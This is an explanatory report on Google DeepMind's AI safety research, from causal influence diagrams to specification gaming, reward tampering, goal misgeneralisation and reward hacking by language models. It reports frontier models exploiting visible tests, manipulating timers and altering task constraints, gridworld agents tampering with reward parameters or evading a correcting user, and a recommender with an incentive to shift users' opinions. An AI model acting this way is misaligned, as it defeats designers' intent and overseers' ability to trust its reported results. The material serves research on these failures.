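# From causal incentive theory to oversight experiments at Google DeepMind

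## The researchers and the ideas they started from

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial-intelligence laboratory. Since at least 2017, some of its researchers have worked on the safety problem of making an AI system do what its designers intend, not merely what they literally asked for. In their early papers, they classified the ways a system can exploit a badly chosen goal and used causal diagrams to prove what a system has an incentive to observe or control. In much of their later work, they train and test language models. This work includes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) and a series of experiments in which AI models debate each other before a judge. The causal research has continued during the same period. Both the theorems and the experiments use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

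### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by trial and error. If the agent is a robot vacuum cleaner, its state at each step might include where it is, how full its battery is, and how much dust lies in front of it. In each state it takes an action, such as driving forward or returning to its dock. The rule that maps each state to an action is called its policy. After each action the robot receives a reward, which is a number. The designer might award one point for every gram of dust it picks up. The designer sets the goal through the reward, and the robot learns how to reach it through training, without being shown a good route.

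The quantity that training pushes up is the return, the sum of the rewards over a run. Designers usually count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If $r_i$ is the reward for the action at step $i$, and $T$ is the last step, the return from step $i$ onwards is

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T.$$

Suppose the robot can either clean the hall now for 3 points, or spend two steps crossing the flat for no points and then clean the kitchen for 5. The run ends after either job. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, which is more than the hall. With γ = 0.5, it is worth only 1.25, which is less. With γ = 0, only the reward for the present action counts, so training never gives the robot a reason to cross the flat.

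During training the robot tries different actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with a higher return more likely. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the text it produces next, and the reward may be a score from a person or another model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "ordinary RL" for training that maximises the expected sum of present and future rewards, to distinguish it from the paper's own method, which leaves out future rewards.

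### When the reward differs from the intention

The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor, but the robot is rewarded for the dust it picks up. It gets more reward if it tips out its bin and vacuums up the same dust again than if it cleans the flat once and stops. An algorithm that learns to do this is working correctly, because it has found a policy with a high return, and the mistake is in the reward.

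In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended. In one of their examples, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. This was a bad result for anyone who wanted the blocks stacked, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is a good one for someone who only wants to compare learning algorithms, since the agent found a new way to reach the objective.

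A flipped block is harmless, but this kind of failure becomes a safety problem when the agent can affect things that matter, because the agent works competently at a different task from the one intended. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach instead of giving them good directions. They also argue that better algorithms make the problem worse. If the reward is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may never find the loophole and may settle on something close to what the designer intended, while a strong one finds an intricate solution that is nothing like it. So designers have to specify their goals more exactly as algorithms improve.

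The usual remedy is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward, which Farquhar and colleagues call patching. For example, the owner who catches the robot emptying its bin on the carpet can take points off for it. But patching only works if the overseer, meaning the person, model or combination of the two that judges the agent's actions, can recognise the behaviour as bad.

Farquhar and colleagues support the worry with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In the second game of its match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. This did no harm because the rules of Go settle who has won, so the reward was exactly right. Where the reward may be wrong, an agent whose strategy the overseer cannot follow may have discovered something good that people had missed, or it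 may have reached an unfamiliar situation in which the reward no longer tracks what anyone wants. Krakovna and colleagues had already put the flipped block and Move 37 at opposite ends of one spectrum, and admitted that they had no objective way to tell such solutions apart. AlphaGo shows that an AI system can exceed expert understanding in one game. Farquhar and colleagues expect, but do not try to prove, that AI systems will exceed their overseers' understanding in open-ended work, where nobody can write down the rules for winning.

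### The team and the working group

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, introduce their group as the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They describe it as the laboratory's principal group for technical work against existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable and permanent disaster. Their summary covers seven areas:

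- control and monitoring of AI agents, including the reasoning that models write out before they answer
- "deep alignment", which means work with the developers of Gemini, Google's family of models, on how those models behave
- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model
- amplified oversight, the use of AI help to bring an overseer's judgement close to that of someone who understood all the reasons for an output
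- evaluations that test whether a model is misaligned
- frontier safety, which deals with severe risks from the most capable models
- causal alignment, the present home of the research on incentives

The papers from 2017 to 2021 came from safety researchers at DeepMind before the team had its current name and form. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) write that the group had "evolved into" the AGI Safety & Alignment team since its previous summary. They also describe causal incentives as a "long-running stream" of the team's research, and say that much of it involves people from outside the company.

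Most of those outsiders belong to the Causal Incentives Working Group. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Ryan Carey (2024) recalls discussing Judea Pearl's causal models with Tom Everitt of DeepMind in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Pearl is a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. According to the institute, Carey and Everitt founded the working group in late 2020, with other researchers from Oxford and the University of Toronto. Everitt had already published work on causal diagrams with DeepMind colleagues in 2019.

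The founders worried that an agent might have an incentive to avoid correction, manipulate its users or interfere with its own learning. In a 2021 post, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues add that training often shapes such incentives in subtle and surprising ways. They wanted a formal theory for identifying these incentives in advance. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, which records what an agent observes, affects and is rewarded for.

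Most members of the Causal Incentives Working Group come from universities rather than DeepMind. Slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) for the tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* show thirteen members, as do slides by Richens and Everitt (2024) for *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In both years, only Everitt and Jonathan Richens worked at Google DeepMind. The others in 2024 came from Oxford, Imperial College, King's College London, New York University, Barcelona, Chalmers and Chicago. Some of the papers on the group's website have no DeepMind author, so they don't count as the safety team's output.

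### The people

Everitt wrote or co-wrote most of the causal papers. In 2017, when he was already at DeepMind and also affiliated with the Australian National University, he helped write *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of test environments. Two of his co-authors on that paper, Shane Legg and Victoria Krakovna, appear throughout this report. Legg co-founded DeepMind, is its chief AGI scientist, and in 2024 was the safety team's executive sponsor. Krakovna has a Harvard doctorate in statistics and machine learning and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of technology. According to the speaker's note for her Tufts University talk, *Paradigms of AI alignment*, she is often best known for her database of specification gaming examples.

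Jonathan Uesato and Ramana Kumar worked with Krakovna on the 2020 article and were joint lead authors of *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), a paper on agents that can influence their own feedback. Kumar came to the subject from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), a profile by Revathi Kumar, describes him as a Cambridge doctoral student recommended for a $36,750 grant to apply such methods to machines that reason about themselves. Zachary Kenton's web page lists a doctorate on string theory and cosmology, followed by a postdoctoral post in machine learning at Oxford. At DeepMind he became first author of *Discovering agents* (2022), a causal account of what makes something an agent, written with Kumar and other colleagues.

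Sebastian Farquhar is a co-author of *Discovering agents* and first author of the MONA paper. David Lindner was a core contributor to MONA. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, he also works on evaluations for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Rohin Shah leads the team and was senior author on MONA.

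### Main works, 2017 to 2026

- November 2017: Leike and colleagues, *AI Safety Gridworlds*
- 2019: Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna and Legg, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, from the list of the Causal Incentives Working Group
- April 2020: Krakovna and colleagues, *Specification gaming*
- November 2020: Uesato and colleagues, the paper on decoupled approval
- 2021: Everitt, Carey and colleagues, *Agent Incentives*; also Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*
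- 2022: Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*; in August, Kenton and colleagues, *Discovering agents*
- 2023 and early 2024: theoretical and experimental work on debate, which Shah and colleagues summarise
- May 2024: Richens and Everitt present *Robust agents learn causal world models*
- January 2025: Farquhar and colleagues, *MONA*
- April 2025: *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the team's plan, whose 145 pages a post on vkrakovna, Krakovna's Bluesky feed, announced on the 4th
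- June 2025: Richens (2025), with three co-authors, *General agents contain world models*
- July 2026: Shah and Farquhar, the summary of recent work
- September 2026: Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis introduce the DeepMind Institute, which Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers; Shah and Anca Dragan contribute an essay on keeping AI reasoning readable

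### People, projects or ideas

These dates only partly fit a move from theory to experiment. The oldest entry is a set of test environments, and Richens and his co-authors proved a new theorem five months after MONA appeared. Still, Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to favour more conceptual approaches and has recently changed course.

The link between the theory and the experiments could be the people, in which case the researchers who once proved theorems should now be running experiments. The author lists give this little support. MONA has seven authors, and only Farquhar also appears on the papers that the working group lists. Author lists are a crude guide, though, because they miss advice, unpublished work and anyone who has left.

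The shift from theory to experiments may have been a change in the team's mix of projects, which can happen without anyone changing jobs. Shah and colleagues report that the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time of writing, which made it about 1.9 times its size at the start of 2023. If most of the recruits were experimenters, theory would take up a much smaller share of the team's work even with every theorist still doing theory.

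The ideas may have passed from the theory to the experiments regardless of who ran them, and the evidence for this is more direct. Farquhar and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams of ordinary RL and of MONA, and use a definition from *Agent Incentives* to state which incentive their method removes. Shah and colleagues say that the causal research informs methods based on process supervision, which is feedback on the steps of a task instead of on its final result alone. This is the team's own account, and "informs" could describe a strong or a weak influence. The researchers may have worked out a training method from a causal diagram, or they may have drawn the diagram afterwards to explain a method they already had. The theory helped produce the method only in the first case, but a finished paper can look much the same in either.

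## Specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation

A robot vacuum cleaner can leave the floor dirty for three different reasons. If it tips out its bin to collect the same dust twice, the fault is in the objective as written, and the behaviour is specification gaming. If it learns to rattle its dust sensor against a table leg until the counter goes up, it has changed the process that reports the reward, which is reward tampering. Even if the reward is correct, a robot trained in a flat where all the dust gathers along the walls may learn to sweep along walls, and keep doing so skilfully in a house where the dust lies in the middle of the rooms. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations despite correct training feedback.

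Telling these failures apart matters because they need different fixes. Rewriting the reward would stop the robot that empties its bin, but the wall-sweeping robot already had the right reward and needed training in more varied flats.

### Loopholes in the objective

Krakovna published her list of specification gaming examples in April 2018 with 30 cases, mostly from other researchers' collections. Anyone can submit more through a form, and by April 2020 the list had about 60. She includes only clear hacks, not behaviour that is merely surprising or poor. The list has been useful to her in arguments because people who hear of one case tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole, which is much less convincing when there are fifty cases.

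The best-known case comes from the computer game CoastRunners, where the agent was supposed to finish a boat race as quickly as possible. Its designers also gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks without ever finishing. Extra reward meant to help an agent reach the real goal is called shaping. Krakovna and colleagues explain that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer assigns a value to every position and rewards the agent by the change in value as it moves. Without discounting, a boat that returns to its starting point then earns nothing overall from the shaping, whereas with a fixed reward per block it earns more on every lap.

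The objective that led the agent to flip the Lego block was incomplete. A fuller objective would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to miss until an agent exploits their absence. Designers can avoid writing such conditions by training a reward model on people's judgements, but this method can also be exploited. In one grasping task, a simulated hand hovered between the camera and the object, so the human evaluator thought it was holding the object.

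Krakovna and colleagues also include a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead exploited a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. This counts as specification gaming because they treat the training environment as part of the task specification. This definition is broad. If the specification includes every assumption the designer made about the world, it is hard to think of an unwanted success that isn't a fault in the specification.

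### When the observed reward is wrong

Three years before that article, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had put the boat race under one heading with some imagined cases. In one of these, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In another, an intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum. Their model gives every state $s$ a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which the agent never sees, and a corruption function $C_s$, which determines what it sees instead:

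$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In the shower, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, the highest value. Where nothing is wrong, it leaves the reward unchanged.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the gap between the true reward an agent collects and what the best policy would collect with full knowledge of the environment. The paper proves that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

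For example, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.2 per step when it cleans. These figures may be correct, or the true rewards may be 0 for the shower and 0.8 for cleaning, with a corruption that produces the same observations. The robot cannot learn from experience which is true. Over 100 steps, staying in the shower loses nothing if the observed rewards are correct and 80 points if they are corrupted. Cleaning all the time loses 80 points if they are correct and nothing if they are corrupted. Splitting the time evenly loses 40 points in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

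Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since unlimited corruption leaves no connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Their next theorem is more worrying. It assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even under these assumptions, they construct environments where an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one does almost as badly as possible. With 100 possibly corrupt states, its average regret approaches 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no way to detect a false reward. They propose letting it learn about a state while it is in other states. The work on decoupled approval returns to this idea.

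Leike and colleagues built gridworlds that test agents on this gap between true and observed reward. Each environment is a grid of at most ten cells by ten, with a reward function that the agent sees and a hidden performance function that scores what the designers want. They call it a specification problem when the two functions differ and a robustness problem when they are the same. In their version of the boat race, the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can earn as much by stepping back and forth on one tile as by sailing round the track, but the performance function counts only progress round the track. In another grid, the agent has to water tomatoes, but its reward is the number that *look* watered, and they all look watered when it puts a bucket over its head.

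Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score in the specification problems. Neither algorithm could account for a score it couldn't see, and the researchers expected this result. They concede that the test can seem unfair to the agent. The grids are more useful as a minimum standard for proposed remedies, because a method that fails on a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to be safe in a more complicated environment.

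### Tampering with the reward process

The corruption model treats a badly chosen reward and a hijacked one alike. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate them by asking whether the agent exploited a mistake in the process that computes the reward or modified the process. They then divide tampering by its target:

- The agent may change the reward function, for example by hacking the program that calculates the reward.
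- It may interfere with the feedback that trains the reward function, by preventing the user from giving any or by manipulating the user into giving the wrong kind.
- It may falsify the input to the reward function, for example by gluing a picture in front of its camera so that the task looks finished.

The running example is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Each type of object has a reward parameter of +1 or −1, which the agent can flip by standing on a certain tile. With the intended settings, one diamond and two rocks in the goal area are worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent should bring only the diamond, for a reward of 1. An optimal agent under ordinary RL instead sets both parameters to +1 first and brings all three objects, for a reward of 3.

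The grid also contains a user, who corrects the parameters when the agent passes. An agent can therefore keep a faulty reward function by walking round the user, without touching the parameters. In the 2019 scheme this is feedback tampering. In the 2021 version of the paper, which Kumar and Krakovna joined as authors, it is a form of tampering with the reward function, which leaves only two main types. This follows from a new definition, under which an agent tampers with its reward function when it breaks the conditions under which the designers meant that function to be set. One of those conditions is that the agent doesn't avoid the user.

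To identify tampering under this definition, someone must first decide which tiles are the reward function and which are ordinary floor, because the agent's movements alone don't show it. In a toy grid the designer declares this, but when the reward is a person's approval, it is much less clear where the reward process ends.

For a long time there were few real examples of reward tampering. In a later review of her list, Krakovna counted as tampering a case where an agent exploited a bug in the Atari game Q*bert to score millions of points. But she knew of no real agent that had taken control of its own reward channel, and thought the agents of the time probably had too few actions available to do so.

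### Correct feedback and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order it didn't know. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, the landscape often contained an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, steering skilfully round obstacles but losing more and more reward, although it could observe every loss.

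When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was also a failure to generalise, but the agent had lost its competence and was no longer pursuing anything. This failure also lowered the score less, since an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this landscape, while the agent that followed the anti-expert scored far below zero.

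The paper defines goal misgeneralisation in terms of capability and consistency with a goal. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and inconsistent with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal or have desires. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, although the definition relies on it to distinguish failing to do the intended task from doing another one.

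The failure does not depend on reinforcement learning either. The same researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

Goal misgeneralisation is easiest to distinguish from specification gaming by comparing the objective the designers intend, the objective they train with, and the objective that best describes what the system does. In specification gaming, the training objective differs from the intended one, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the system's behaviour differs from what the training objective specifies.

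### Cases that fit two classes

The agent with the bucket on its head fits two categories. Leike and colleagues present it as reward gaming, while in the later scheme it is input tampering. Everitt and Hutter accept the overlap, and in the 2021 version they describe input tampering as a kind of reward gaming in which a false input makes the reward function give the wrong reward.

A harder case is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Asked how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model's training included few harmful questions, and that it learned to give informative answers to everything. If so, this is goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If these raters would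 have preferred the shoplifting advice, the feedback was wrong and the specification was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters preferred the harmful answers to such questions and others did not, and Shah and colleagues leave the matter open. Adding more harmful questions to the training might fix a model that had generalised badly, but would make the problem worse if raters preferred the harmful answers.

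*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering can be a kind of goal misgeneralisation. This makes sense for an agent that has learned to pursue the reward signal for its own sake, because it does the intended task and looks well trained as long as it cannot reach the mechanism that produces the signal. The paper also notes that a designer can specify a goal badly and the system can then generalise badly from it.

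The three classes are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for a failure than for sorting cases into separate categories. Designers cannot use them to predict whether a failure will happen, as another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows. Agents in a grid gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught them, and they could pick up shields for protection. Shields were worth having in the first 25 steps, when there were nearly always monsters about, but later the agents had often destroyed all the monsters. In 200-step episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, but one trained on 100-step episodes did not. The reward was correct for both agents. The definition of goal misgeneralisation fits this result but could not have been used to predict it.

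The examples also don't show how often specification gaming happens. People submit cases to Krakovna's list because they are striking, and nobody submits runs where nothing odd happened. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) started a similar public collection for goal misgeneralisation in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, and it has the same limitation. Many of the cases in that paper came from environments the researchers had designed to produce the failure, and they say such cases reveal little about how likely it is in practice.

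By 2025 the team was dividing up the subject differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent, so that harms in the same group would call for similar countermeasures. It uses "misalignment" only for harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and "mistakes" for other harm the system causes by itself. The agent that follows the anti-expert could fall into either group, depending on what we think it knows.

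### Reward hacking by language models

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a program can check the answer. This has made it easier to observe reward hacking, which is specification gaming that exploits a reward signal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, describes reports by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In METR's tests, frontier models exploited tests they could see, used cached answers and manipulated the timer that measured their performance. Manipulating the timer is close to what Everitt and Hutter meant by tampering.

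*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited one set of tool-use tasks, with rates from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero both tried to change a task's constraints to succeed at it. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without that training, which exploited only 0.6% of its tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this suggestive, which is as much as a comparison within one family under one protocol can support. The two Claude models had also been through reinforcement learning, and they solved 86% and 88% of the tasks with no recorded exploits.

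Those zeros do not necessarily count against the argument that better algorithms make gaming worse. That argument concerns a stronger algorithm with the *same* flawed reward, and Anthropic may well have trained its models on better rewards or specifically against such exploits. A test can also miss hacking that a model is capable of. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played text games one after another and kept their memory of earlier games. Two of the five models showed no hacking. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the successor to one of the models with a perfect score), often needed several games to find the exploit, so a short test could easily have missed it. Once a model had used the exploit, it almost always used it again. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling such results into one rate, and asks researchers to report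 how many runs they did, whether the model could inspect the scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists once they close the loophole.

When no program can grade a task, a model may act as judge, sometimes of its own output, and evidence of reward hacking is harder to interpret. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small model was trained to write stories using its own verification of them. It began to insert stray non-English tokens into its sentences, and its score for repetitiveness rose from 11.5 to 13.6. The tokens suggest hacking because they are hard to explain as good writing. The extra repetition is weaker evidence, because training can make a model repetitive even if the judge doesn't reward repetition.

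*Countdown-Code* (2026) is more directly relevant to the boundary between the classes. It trained several small models in an environment for studying reward hacking, first on examples and then with reinforcement learning, and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The paper reports that hacking on HumanEval increased in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the rate rose from 0.03 before training to 0.38 afterwards, and the exploits worked differently from those in the training environment. This is not goal misgeneralisation as Shah and colleagues define it, because the training feedback was faulty. But the faulty reward alone cannot explain why the models used different exploits on HumanEval, which also depends on how they generalised from that reward.

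## What it means for an agent to have an incentive

The designers of the CoastRunners agent learned only after training it that hitting green blocks earned more reward than finishing the race. A theory of incentives should reveal such problems earlier, from a description of the task. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors describe the task with a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows join chance, decision and utility nodes. Decision analysts had long used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues instead assume that a trained system will make good decisions, and use the diagram to predict what it will do.

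### Building a diagram

The main safety example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. The designers want it to match posts to the user's interests without polarising the user, who might then click more predictably.

The diagram for this system has five nodes. The posts to show are a decision node, which the agent sets, and the clicks are a utility node, which the agent maximises. The other three are chance nodes: the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's influenced opinions, meaning the ones the user holds after seeing the posts. These arrows connect them:

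- original opinions → model of original opinions
- model of original opinions → posts to show
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts to show → influenced opinions
- posts to show → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

Most of the arrows represent causal effects, so intervening to change the variable at the tail could change the variable at the head. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the variable at its tail when it decides. Here the agent knows its model of the user's opinions but not the opinions themselves. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves the utility node.

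A directed path follows the arrows forwards, such as posts → influenced opinions → clicks. Influence travels only along directed paths, while information can also travel backwards. In a later post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example that wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground does not make it rain. An analyst who drew arrows for mere correlations would therefore misjudge what the agent can control.

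The graph records which variables affect which, but not by how much. For that, Everitt and colleagues use a structural causal influence model

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the graph, $\mathcal{E}$ contains a random factor for each node, $P$ gives the probabilities of those factors, and $F$ contains a function for each node except the decision. For example, the influenced opinions $O$ are a function of the original opinions, the posts and a random factor that stands for everything the model leaves out. The decision has no function until the agent adopts a policy $\pi$.

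Since all the chance is in the random factors, an analyst can keep them fixed, change the decision and see what would have happened to the same user. $X_d$ is the value that a variable $X$ would have taken if the decision had been $d$. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility, then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$ but the agent's actual decision stays the same. In the recommender, this could be the number of clicks on political posts from a user who has the opinions they would have formed after seeing apolitical ones. Nobody can observe such a user, but the model still determines the number of clicks.

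### Knowing and responding

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by observing it before it decides. Let $\mathcal{V}^*$ be the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. A variable $X$ that is not downstream of the decision $D$ has value of information if

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}),$$

where the model on the left has an information link from $X$ to the decision and the model on the right does not.

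To check this on the graph, one asks whether $X$ could give the agent new information about the utility. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It sees the user's step count and an estimate of the distance walked, which a program computes from the step count alone. The step count is useful evidence of physical activity. Once the system has it, the distance estimate adds nothing, because the only path from the estimate to physical activity runs through the count.

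The general rule is called d-separation. Where a path runs straight through a variable, or where the variable is a common cause of its two neighbours on the path, observing it blocks the flow of information. Where two arrows meet at a variable, the path is blocked *unless* someone observes that variable or one of its effects. A burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm, for instance, and they are unrelated until it rings. After that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. A graph admits value of information for $X$ if and only if, once the link $X \to D$ is in place,

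$$X \not\perp \boldsymbol{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

In words, $X$ is not d-separated from $\boldsymbol{U}^D$, the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's observations other than $X$. $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of all the agent's observations.

A *response incentive* concerns what the agent's decision depends on, whether or not the agent observes it directly. $X$ has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, there are some value $x$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random factors for which

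$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

There is a response incentive on $X$ if an outside change to $X$ would sometimes change the decision $D$ of every optimal agent. To test for this graphically, one deletes the information links from observations that cannot help the agent, which gives the "minimal reduction" of the graph, and then looks for a directed path from $X$ to $D$.

A variable can have value of information without a response incentive, or the reverse. Everitt and colleagues show this with an imaginary university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and gender has no effect on grades. Race has no value of information because the predictor already has the school as an input. But it does have a response incentive, because a different race could have meant a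 different school and so a different prediction. If the university removes the school from the inputs, race no longer has a response incentive, but it now has value of information because it would improve the predictions. The predictor might then find some unexpected correlate of race in the data. A designer who checked for only one of the two would miss a problem in one version of the system.

In safety work a response incentive is often desirable. An agent with a shutdown button ought to behave differently when somebody presses it.

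### Controlling

A variable has *value of control* if the agent would gain from being able to set it. Let $g^X$ be a new rule for determining $X$ from the variables that feed into it. $X$ has value of control if

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}],$$

so an agent that chose both its policy and the rule for $X$ would do better than one that chose only its policy. The graphical test is a directed path from $X$ to a utility node in the minimal reduction. In the fitness example, dirty gym clothes are worth observing as evidence of exercise, but they have no value of control, since nobody gets fitter by having their clothes dirtied.

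Value of control includes things that the agent has no way of achieving. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that under this definition a chess program always has an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns at once. They wanted a notion that covered only what the agent can influence through its own decision. The 2021 paper calls it the *instrumental control incentive*. $X$ has one, in a situation where the agent observes $\mathbf{pa}^D$, if under every optimal policy $\pi^*$ some decision $d$ would change the expected utility by way of $X$ alone:

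$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq 0.$$

In their later post, Everitt and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives by imagining an agent with two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. If the choice made with the first copy affects the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$. On the graph, this requires a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

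Applied to the recommender, the four tests give these results:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Influenced opinions | no | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks | no | no | yes | yes |

The system cannot learn the influenced opinions or the clicks before it chooses the posts, since both come afterwards. It would gain from controlling the user's original opinions but cannot do so. The designers are worried about the last "yes" for influenced opinions.

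### Clicks gained by changing a user's mind

We can illustrate this incentive with invented numbers. Suppose the system chooses between two posts today, and its utility is the expected total number of clicks today and tomorrow. Suppose also that tomorrow's clicks depend only on the user's opinion. Post A gets 0.5 expected clicks today and leaves the user's opinion unchanged, which leads to 0.5 tomorrow. Post B gets only 0.4 today, but it shifts the user's opinion, which leads to 0.8 tomorrow. An optimal system shows Post B because its total is 1.2 clicks, compared with 1.0 for Post A.

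To apply the definition, we keep post B but give the user the opinion they would have held after post A. Today's clicks stay at 0.4, while tomorrow's fall to 0.5. The total is 0.9 instead of 1.2, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

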